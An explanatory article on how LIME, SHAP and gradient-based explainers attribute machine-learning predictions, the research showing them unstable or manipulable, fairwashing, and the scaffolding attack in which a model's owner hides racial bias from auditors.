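# LIME, SHAP and other post-hoc explainers: how they can be manipulated, why they disagree, and why toolkits kept them

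## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction (2016–2017)

A post-hoc explainer is a method for finding out why an already trained machine-learning model made a particular prediction. The two dominant methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which appeared in 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which followed in 2017. Both produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature, such as an applicant's income or a word in a message, a number for its share in one prediction. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) cites uses in law, medicine, finance and science. From 2019 on, researchers showed that a model's builder can manipulate the attributions and that different explainers often give conflicting attributions for the same prediction, yet commercial and open-source toolkits kept offering these explainers.

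The methods exist because many models are black boxes, meaning that a person can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Some models, such as a forest of a thousand decision trees, are too large to read the way one reads a short formula. Others are secret because a vendor treats the model as its property and only lets outsiders submit inputs and collect outputs.

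Lenders, courts and hospitals have a particular reason to want explanations, since they decide about one person at a time and a model that is right on average may still be wrong about that person. Slack and colleagues describe doctors and judges who need to spot a model's errors and biases before deciding how far to rely on it, and regulators who must judge a model for bail, parole or credit with only query access. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. If the doctor also learns that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for the prediction and "no fatigue" against it, she can check those reasons against her medical knowledge. Explanations may also expose a fault that accuracy figures hide. In one known case, a patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and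 the validation data, so a model could score well by using the number. An attribution would list the ID among the reasons for the prediction, making the fault easy to see.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

LIME explains a model's prediction for a single input by fitting a small linear model, or weighted sum, to the black box's behaviour around that input, without trying to describe the whole model. It relies on the fact that a complicated function can look simple close up, much as a curve looks straight under magnification.

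Suppose a classifier has assigned a newsgroup post to an atheism forum rather than a Christian one. LIME first represents the post as a row of ones, one for each word present. It then makes altered copies, called perturbations, by changing random ones to zeros, which removes those words, and records the probability the classifier gives each copy. Copies that keep more of the post get more weight. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted results using only a handful of words, and each word's coefficient is its attribution.

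Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ the input, $z$ a perturbation and $z'$ the same perturbation written as ones and zeros. The linear model $g$ is chosen from the family $G$ of linear models. The sum is the squared error between the two models, weighted by closeness $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as distance grows. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. It is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ features and infinite otherwise. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so LIME first selects $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits a model on those features by weighted least squares.

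The user has to choose several settings, including $K$, $\sigma$, the distance measure and how to perturb the input. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For tables of numbers, Slack and colleagues made LIME-style perturbations by adding random noise to every feature value. LIME takes longer to explain larger models. With 5,000 perturbations, explaining a prediction from a forest of a thousand trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

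Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, the on/off features may be too coarse to explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of image patches can't reveal why, because the tint covers the whole image. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear explanation will be faithful to what it computes. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the model on the perturbed inputs and showing the user the result. This check addresses the second limit, but it only measures the fit at the points LIME generated.

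### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

SHAP builds on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what several players earn together. What each player adds depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Several researchers had already applied this method to predictions, treating features as players, before Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed it into SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

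A hypothetical credit model adds 20 points of risk for late payments, 10 for high debt, and 6 more if an applicant has both, so an applicant with both scores 36. Explaining this score requires a baseline, a reference input whose values stand in for features treated as absent. Here it is an applicant with neither problem, who scores 0. Adding late payments first raises the score by 20, and adding them second raises it by 26, because the extra 6 then applies. The average, 23, is the attribution for late payments. High debt adds 10 or 16, so its attribution is 13. The two attributions sum to 36, and each includes half of the extra 6 points.

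For a set $F$ of features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is what $i$ adds to that group, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the credit example there are two orders and each fraction is one half.

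The values sum to 36 because they satisfy completeness, the rule that attributions must add up to the prediction minus the reference output, which is the model's output for the baseline. Game theorists call this rule efficiency. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy and add two other conditions. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features. Their central theorem proves that among all explanations that are sums of feature contributions, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

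The theorem assumes a way to compute $v(S)$. Most models cannot accept a blank in place of an age or an income, so someone has to decide how to represent an absent feature. People usually run SHAP with background data, a set of baselines over which it averages. To score the group "late payments only", it copies the applicant's late payments into every background record, leaves each record's own debt in place, runs the model on all of them and takes the mean. Suppose the background consists of four people, none with late payments and one with high debt. Late payments alone then score $(20+20+20+36)/4=24$, and the reference output is 2.5, the mean score of the four unaltered records. The attributions become 23.75 for late payments and 9.75 for debt. They sum to 33.5, which is 36 minus 2.5, so completeness holds, but the new baseline has changed the attributions.

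With two features there are four groups to score. With $M$ features there are $2^M$, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, put the practical ceiling for exact calculation at about 20 features. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, gets around this by sampling groups and fitting a weighted linear regression to the results, as LIME does. What distinguishes it is the weight. A group of $|z'|$ features gets

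$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weight, squared error and no complexity penalty, the regression over all groups returns exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full one, which forces the fit through both points and guarantees completeness. With ten features, each group of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and each group of five about 0.0014. LIME's weight falls steadily as features are removed, whereas KernelSHAP gives the most weight to the smallest and largest groups, where a single feature's effect is easiest to see.

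The credit example can be solved by hand. With the applicant who has neither problem as the baseline, the SHAP fit must match the scores of 0 and 36 exactly, so the two attributions sum to 36. The two cases with only one problem, which score 20 and 10, carry equal weight, so the best fit misses both by the same amount and gives attributions of 23 and 13. A LIME-style regression with an intercept, fitted to the same four scores with a weight of 1 on the applicant's full profile and half as much for each feature removed, gives coefficients of 24 and 14. Its fitted score for the applicant is 35.3 instead of 36. This small gap illustrates Lundberg and Lee's objection that LIME chooses its weights by rule of thumb and therefore breaks local accuracy, consistency or both.

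### Explainers that use the model's slope

LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's outputs. Gradient-based methods use the slope of the output with respect to each feature, so they work only on models that have such a slope, mainly neural networks. Four gradient-based methods recur in the later literature.

The gradient at an input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output would change if only that feature changed by a tiny amount. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the size of each slope to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the class score.

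Gradient times input multiplies the slope for each feature by that feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

SmoothGrad makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients computed for them. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues proposed it in *SmoothGrad* (2017) because a network's gradients can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person.

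*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies each feature's average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. The attribution for feature $i$ is $(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$, where $F$ is the model. The attributions satisfy completeness, which means they sum to $F(x)-F(x')$.

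If the two features in the credit example can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, their slopes at the applicant's position are 26 and 16. Gradient times input therefore gives 26 and 16, which sum to 42 for a score of 36 because the method counts the joint effect twice, once for each feature. SmoothGrad's average converges to the same two numbers. Integrated gradients gives 23 and 13, the same as the Shapley values, though the two methods can differ on other functions.

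Raw slopes have a more serious weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the feature no importance, even though the feature accounts for the entire output. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along the path from the baseline, including the section where the function rises, so it assigns the feature an importance of 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input causes another problem, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. If black pixels have the value zero, the explanation can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the model classifies the image correctly.

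### Probes unlike any real case

LIME and KernelSHAP both explain a model's prediction for one real input by running the model on many invented inputs, which can be unrealistic. Suppose a 46-year-old with 25 years in work applies for a loan, and the background data include a 19-year-old with one year in work. To estimate what the applicant's work history contributes without her age, KernelSHAP keeps her 25 years in work but replaces her age with 19. The model then scores an impossible applicant, who has worked for longer than they have been alive. LIME can produce a similar record because it changes each column independently, without keeping age consistent with years in work.

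Such a record is an off-distribution probe, a perturbation unlike anything in the data the model receives in use. Its values are individually ordinary but impossible in combination, which happens whenever features depend on one another and the explainer varies them separately. Training does nothing to make the model's output reasonable for such records, because no real case resembles them. The regression is still fitted to that output, so the attribution for the 46-year-old depends partly on how the model scores people who cannot exist.

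Researchers were partly aware of this in 2017. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional expectation, which means an absent feature should take values that go with the known ones. For someone with 25 years in work, a missing age should be filled in with ages from about 40 upwards. Those expectations are hard to compute, and Lundberg and Lee offer feature independence as an optional simplifying assumption, which allows values that don't go together to be mixed. The same year, Sundararajan and colleagues noted that Shapley-style calculations use combinations of input and baseline that may differ greatly from anything seen in training. They speculated that this could distort the attributions but did not test it. Slack and colleagues later plotted records of criminal defendants together with LIME-style perturbations of them, and the two sets were distributed very differently even in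 two dimensions. The builder of a biased model can exploit this difference.

### What the two papers claimed, and how they tested it

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed that LIME faithfully explains the predictions of any classifier, and that its explanations help people, including those with no training in machine learning, decide which models to trust. They tested faithfulness on models simple enough to check. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten features for any one prediction. On both datasets, LIME recovered over 90 percent of the features that mattered to the models' predictions. This is an easy test for a method that looks for ten features, and the result may not carry over to the large models for which people want explanations.

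Two more experiments used simulated users. In the first, the researchers declared a quarter of the features untrustworthy and checked whether explanations revealed which predictions depended on them. LIME did better than the three alternatives. In the second, they built pairs of random forests with almost equal validation accuracy. One forest in each pair relied more on planted spurious features and did at least five percentage points worse on test data. The simulated users picked the better forest more reliably with LIME's explanations than with those from a method that removes features one at a time until the prediction flips.

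The LIME paper went further than most papers of the time in testing explanations on people. In the first test, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. One scored 94.0 percent on held-out posts but 57.3 percent on a new collection of web pages, while the other scored 88.6 and 69.0 percent. The first classifier had learned from irrelevant words in the message headers, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, 99 percent of them atheist. A hundred people in each condition saw explanations from both classifiers and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and they did best when LIME was combined with a routine that selects a varied set of examples to show. The simpler feature-removal method also led people to the right classifier,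 so part of the benefit came from seeing any list of influential words.

Another group of workers improved the worse classifier by removing words that looked irrelevant. Ten people started, and successive rounds produced 250 retrained classifiers. Three rounds took just under eleven minutes of a person's time, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the new pages.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, without explanations. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy background, 3 trusted the model and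 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large, but the sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The same students also answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group, so some of the shift may come from a second look. In this test and those with the newsgroup posts, the fault came from the data, and nobody had tried to hide it from the explainer.

Lundberg and Lee relied more on mathematics to make their case. They argued that there is strong reason to use Shapley values in any method that explains a prediction by adding up feature contributions, because only Shapley values satisfy their three conditions. They counted six existing methods in that class, including LIME. They also reported that, on decision trees, KernelSHAP gave accurate estimates with fewer runs of the model than earlier ways of sampling Shapley values. In a test on 20 images of handwritten digits, they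 erased the pixels that each method marked as separating an 8 from a 3. The erasures shifted the classifier's output further toward 3 when the method's estimates were closer to Shapley values.

Their user studies tested whether SHAP divides credit the way people do. Thirty Mechanical Turk workers read about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only fever or only cough, 2 if the patient has both and 0 with neither. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Shapley values give each symptom 1, the average of the 5 it adds if counted first and the 3 it takes away if counted second. Another 52 people divided five dollars among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly and whose joint winnings depended on the best individual score. Shapley values give them three dollars, two dollars and nothing. In both studies, people's most common answers agreed with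 SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues.

In these studies, a good explanation is assumed to be one that matches what people who understand the model would say, which is reasonable for rules this short. But the participants knew the whole rule before they began, so the results are evidence about whether the division seems fair, not about whether SHAP would help anyone find out what an unfamiliar model does. The stories also required no background data. A patient with a fever and no cough is realistic, so these tests could not detect any harm from asking a model about impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in work.

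## The first evidence that explanations are fragile (2017–2019)

Between 2017 and 2019, six studies documented three ways a post-hoc explanation can mislead. An explanation is unstable when it changes a lot between two nearly identical inputs that get nearly the same prediction. It is insensitive to the model when it stays much the same after someone replaces the trained model with one that has learned nothing. It gives false reassurance when it leads people to trust a model they would reject if they could see how it works. A method can fail in one of these ways but not another. For example, the plain gradient is unstable, but it depends heavily on what the model has learned.

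### Instability

If two inputs are almost the same and the model treats them alike, one would expect their explanations to be alike too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this expectation into a measurement. Around an input $x$, they searched for the nearby point $x'$ at which the explanation changes most relative to the change in the input:

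$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of attributions for $x$. If moving the input by 0.1 moves the attributions by 0.5, the ratio is 5. No particular value is correct, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing methods.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the stability of LIME and SHAP on standard tabular datasets, using normally trained random forests as the models to explain. In the Boston house-price data, they found nearly identical records with considerably different explanations. A toy problem with two features suggests why. Both tools gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but for a small neural network, their attributions varied sharply between neighbouring points and LIME and SHAP often disagreed with each other.

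They found the same instability in images. A network labelled a photograph a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308 and an almost indistinguishable copy with probability 0.7307, but the gradient-based explanations of the two looked very different. Overall, explainers that perturb the input were less stable than those that use gradients. LIME and SHAP are slow, so the researchers allowed them only 40 evaluations in each search for a nearby input with a very different explanation, against 200 for the other methods. The gap may therefore be larger than measured.

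Some of this movement may come from the model rather than the explainer. The formula does not require the two predictions to match, and a random forest's output jumps whenever a value crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so a faithful explanation may have to jump too. LIME's random choice of perturbations can also cause differences. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether an explanation should be steadier than the model it explains, and answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence, including noise, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs the influences that hold across similar cases.

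Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had already studied deliberate attempts to disturb explanations. They took 512 photographs that a neural network classified correctly and explained each prediction with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. As a comparison, they first shifted every pixel's value slightly up or down at random. The labels stayed the same, but with all three methods, on average less than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. The visible change was less dramatic, since the overall shape of the importance maps stayed largely intact.

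Deliberately designed changes altered the explanations much more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. The problem extended beyond feature attributions to influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training examples that affected it most. In a test with pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five after a designed change.

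Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network, not the explainers. The gradient is the model's correct slope at both images, and the two slopes differ. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so changing the image cannot change its gradient. In a nonlinear model with thousands of inputs, tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in slope. Consistent with this, explanations were harder to disturb for the smaller images of a second dataset. An explanation can therefore be faithful at one exact point and still be a poor guide to what matters in the picture.

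Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made explanations match a picture they chose. For instance, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its explanation closely resembled the explanation for a photograph of a cat. They did this for six explanation methods, including integrated gradients, on 100 images each. The alterations were hardly visible, every classification stayed the same, and the network's output barely changed. Results were comparable for three other network architectures and a second dataset.

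Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically why this works. Imagine a model with two features as a landscape, where a position on the map is an input and the height there is the model's output. All inputs with the same output lie on a contour line, and the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to that line. As you walk along the contour, the uphill direction turns slowly where the line bends gently, but it turns sharply within a step or two at a corner. An explanation built from the gradient changes with it, although the output stays the same. The networks they tested are made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so their contours have many sharp corners. An image also has one dimension for every pixel, so there are a great many directions in which the input can change without changing the output.

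They put this as a bound. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, then for two points $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output,

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the area and $d$ is the distance between the points measured along the contour. Low curvature therefore rules out a large change over a short distance, while high curvature permits one without guaranteeing it. The proof applies to a version of the network with rounded kinks and to the gradient method. For the other five methods the evidence is experimental.

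One repair suggested by the bound is to calculate the explanation on a copy of the network with its kinks rounded off, while the original network still makes the predictions. This largely restored the original explanations of the manipulated images. It also made explanations substantially harder to manipulate, even for someone who knew about the rounding. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed a separate calculation for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies. The drawback of rounding is that the explanation describes a slightly different network from the one making the predictions.

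### Insensitivity to the model

Explanations of image classifiers usually take the form of a saliency map, a picture in which brightness or colour marks each pixel's importance. People tend to judge these maps by eye, and one that outlines the bird in a bird photograph looks convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the trained model at all. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so replacing them with random numbers should change any map that reflects that learning.

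"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, in a large network trained on photographs and in smaller ones trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which highlights coarse regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, also stayed almost the same. Maps that don't change when the weights are randomised can't help someone find a fault in what the network has learned.

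Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution stayed similar. But the signs became scrambled almost at once, so pixels that had counted for the class were now about as likely to count against it as for it, a change that a viewer looking only at brightness would miss. Both methods multiply a slope by the input or by its difference from a baseline, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that the input dominates the product, so even random slopes multiplied by a picture of a digit look like the digit.

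In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until their predictions matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of the training images. Such a network has memorised its answers and does no better than chance on new images. Its Guided Backpropagation maps still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the prediction. They compared maps like these with the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, and found them strikingly similar. They traced part of the effect to the design of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. In a network with a single filter, uniform areas of the image all get the same slope while edges get different ones, so the outlines appear whatever the filter's weights are.

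Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the weights change and still misstate what the model computes. Failing them may also be less conclusive than it first appeared. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes later work arguing that the results depend on the images used, and Guided Backpropagation passes a reworked version of the test with several objects in each picture. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or KernelSHAP. Both are less likely to fail in this way because they fit a regression to the model's outputs, which would change if the weights were randomized.

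### False reassurance

The work on instability and insensitivity assumed that whoever supplies the explanation is honest. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) considered how a company that fears an audit could make its unfair model look fair, a practice they called fairwashing. The company leaves the model unchanged and publishes a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates the original and serves as its explanation. Many surrogates can imitate a model about equally well, so a dishonest company can choose one that looks fair.

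The black boxes were random forests, and the surrogates were rule lists, which are short chains of if-then statements. The forests were trained on two datasets. One holds US census records from 1994 and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, holds records of offenders in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. Aïvodji and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model gives them the favourable prediction, and fidelity as the share of people for whom the surrogate and the forest agree. The groups were defined by sex in the census data and by race in the Florida data.

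| Dataset | Gap in the forest | Gap in the chosen surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Florida reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

In both cases the published explanation showed less than half the real gap. An automated auditing tool that ranks features by importance put sex second for the census forest and last for its surrogate. Race fell from fifth to thirteenth in the Florida data. The census result is more worrying because its surrogate agrees with the model about nine people in ten and could pass as a good explanation, whereas the Florida surrogate disagrees with its model about one in four. A surrogate that agreed with the forest about everybody would show the same gap as the forest, so the apparent fairness comes entirely from the people on whom the two differ. An auditor who sees only the rule list cannot check those cases.

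Explanations of single decisions proved even easier to abuse. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at women in the census data whom the forest had classed as low earners and whose neighbourhood of similar people showed a clear gap. For every one of these women, they found a rule list that gave her the same outcome but showed no gap in that neighbourhood. This was easy to achieve because the rule list had to match the forest only on her own case. A person who asks why a lender turned her down is in the same position. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) notes that such people cannot contest a decision if they never learn its real grounds.

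*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves with a small example that a high-fidelity explanation can still mislead. Suppose two features always have the same value, and one of them is sensitive, such as race. The model uses the sensitive feature and the explanation cites the other. The model and the explanation agree about every person, so fidelity is perfect, but the explanation hides the reason people would object to. Real features are rarely identical, though a postcode may reveal enough about race to have the same effect.

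Lakkaraju and Bastani then measured the effect on trust, using data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that used race and gender and left out the two features the students wanted, then prepared three explanations of it with fidelities between 97.3 and 98.9 percent. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model itself or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

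| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted features, without race or gender | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the last explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as seeing the model itself did. The students' written reasons mainly concerned whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this evidently did not stop most of those who saw no mention of race or gender from trusting the model.

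The 41 participants were split into four groups of about ten, so one person's answer could move a group's percentage by roughly ten points. The gap between 9.1 and 88 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio of 9.8 is imprecise. The participants were also students answering a single question, not judges with real cases. Six other students could question the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This is promising for interactive explanations, but six people are too few to establish the result.

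### What nobody had tested by 2019

Most of this evidence came from image classifiers, gradient-based methods or surrogate rules. Lenders and courts mostly work with tables of records, where LIME and SHAP were the standard tools, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had tested those only on honest models. In both studies of false reassurance, the dishonest party chose the explanation. A regulator could guard against that by refusing the company's explanation and running LIME or SHAP on the model independently. (Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, was already arguing for a more radical safeguard, which was to use readable models for high-stakes decisions in the first place.)

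An independent check could fail if a company can build the model itself to mislead the explainer. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues mathematically that developers can shape a model's explanations almost at will during training, because the data do not determine the model's slopes in directions that lead away from real cases. LIME and KernelSHAP have a related weakness because they probe the model with inputs unlike real cases, and the scaffolding attack exploited this in both tools.

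## A biased model that looks fair to LIME and SHAP (2019–2020)

In a scaffolding attack, the owner of a biased model adds a second layer that makes it score real people one way and the artificial inputs an explainer generates another. Slack and colleagues presented the attack in February 2020. They knew the tools well. Sameer Singh had helped create LIME, and the group thanks Scott Lundberg, who developed SHAP with Lee, for discussing the work. They used models that decide by race or sex alone, the most blatant bias available. In most test cases, the explanation still ranked some other feature as most important.

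### The owner, the auditor and the two-part rule

The attack assumes an owner who wants to use a biased model for real decisions and an auditor who must approve it first. The auditor, who may be a regulator or a customer, can only query the model and relies on LIME or SHAP to find out what drives its predictions. If race turns up as an important feature, the auditor will probably refuse, so the owner wants a model that discriminates in use but produces explanations that look harmless during the audit. To build one, the owner needs a sample of the records the model will process in use and some knowledge of how the explainer generates its probes, which is public for both tools.

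The wrapped model $e$ follows a two-part rule:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The biased model $f$ decides by race, while the innocuous model $\psi$ decides by a decoy feature that has nothing to do with race. A detector classifies each incoming record as real or a probe, which determines which model produces the output.

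If $\psi$ scores nearly all of LIME's probes, LIME's regression describes $\psi$ and attributes the outputs to the decoy. LIME's arithmetic is correct, because the decoy does drive the outputs on the probes. The error comes when the auditor assumes that the model scores people the same way it scores probes. This failure differs from the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured. Testing whether neighbouring records get similar explanations would not necessarily reveal it, because LIME's explanations of a wrapped model can name the same decoy for everyone.

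### A worked example with three features

SHAP is harder to deceive than LIME, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model uses race (0 or 1), an irrelevant feature $c$ (0 or 1), and "other", which stands for everything else on a person's record. From "other", the detector can always identify a mixture, meaning a record that combines values from two different people. The model scores real people by race and mixtures by $c$. The baseline is a real person with race 0 and $c$ 0, who scores 0. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for Shapley values computed with a single baseline like this one.

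With three features, there are eight ways to combine the person's values with the baseline's. The table gives the model's output on each combination for two people, both of race 1.

| Values taken from the person | Person with race 1, $c$ 1 | Person with race 1, $c$ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 |
| Race and $c$ | 1 | 0 |
| Race and other | 0 | 1 |
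| $c$ and other | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

For the first person, the output is 1 when $c$ comes from that person and 0 otherwise. Adding $c$ therefore raises the score by 1 whatever order the features are added in, and adding race or the other features never changes it. The exact Shapley values are 0 for race, 1 for $c$ and 0 for the other features. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but race alone decided this person's score.

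The second person also scores 1 because of race, but has the same $c$ as the baseline. Both values are 0, so swapping them changes nothing and $c$ gets an attribution of 0. Completeness still requires the attributions to add up to 1, so race and *other* must account for all of it. The output reaches 1 only when both come from the person, because only then is the record a real one. Each is the second of the two to be added in half of the orders, so each gets an attribution of one half. The disguise has partly failed, because race is now tied for the largest attribution.

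In real data, "other" would be many separate columns. If there were nine, and a single wrong value in any of them were enough to reveal the mixture, race and the nine columns would each get a tenth, so race would not stand out.

LIME has no equivalent safeguard, because its regression does not have to reproduce the person's own score exactly. LIME also perturbs $c$ for everyone, including people whose $c$ equals the baseline's, so the model's output on its probes still follows $c$.

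### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three public datasets and held back a tenth of each for testing. The first, ProPublica's data on Florida defendants, is called COMPAS after the commercial risk score the defendants had received. The researchers built their own biased model rather than using that score, and it labelled defendants by whether they were African-American. Communities and Crime describes places in the United States, and German Credit describes loan applicants. The researchers added artificial columns to the first two datasets as decoys. For German Credit, they used an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. This is the most realistic of the three disguises because an auditor would find that column a sensible basis for a credit decision.

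Before the attack, both explainers correctly ranked the sensitive feature as the most important. The rows for LIME and SHAP below give the share of test cases in which the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place. The last two rows show how often the wrapped model's predictions on real test records matched those of the biased model inside it.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
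|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 6,172 people | 1,994 places | 1,000 applicants |
| Sensitive feature | Race | Share of white residents | Sex |
| LIME, one decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP, one decoy | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP, two decoys | 67% | 71% | – |
| Match, version built against LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Match, version built against SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The attack worked almost perfectly against LIME. For one defendant, race had a coefficient of −0.42 and the decoy had 0 before the attack; afterwards, race had 0 and the decoy had 0.42. When the researchers used two decoys, these ranked first and second in nearly every explanation, and race came third about as often as any other feature. The same group repeated the COMPAS test a year later in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021). LIME's top feature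 changed to a decoy in every case, with either one or two decoys.

The attack worked less well on SHAP than the paper's introduction suggests. SHAP still ranked race first for 16 percent of the COMPAS defendants with one decoy and 33 percent with two, although the introduction states that the explanations did not flag race or any other relevant sensitive feature as important for any test case. Even in the example that Slack and colleagues chose to illustrate the attack on SHAP, race kept part of its attribution. An auditor who read SHAP explanations for 20 randomly chosen defendants would have about a 97 percent chance of seeing race ranked first at least once, even against the more successful one-decoy version. In Communities and Crime, with one decoy, the same auditor would not see race ranked first for any case.

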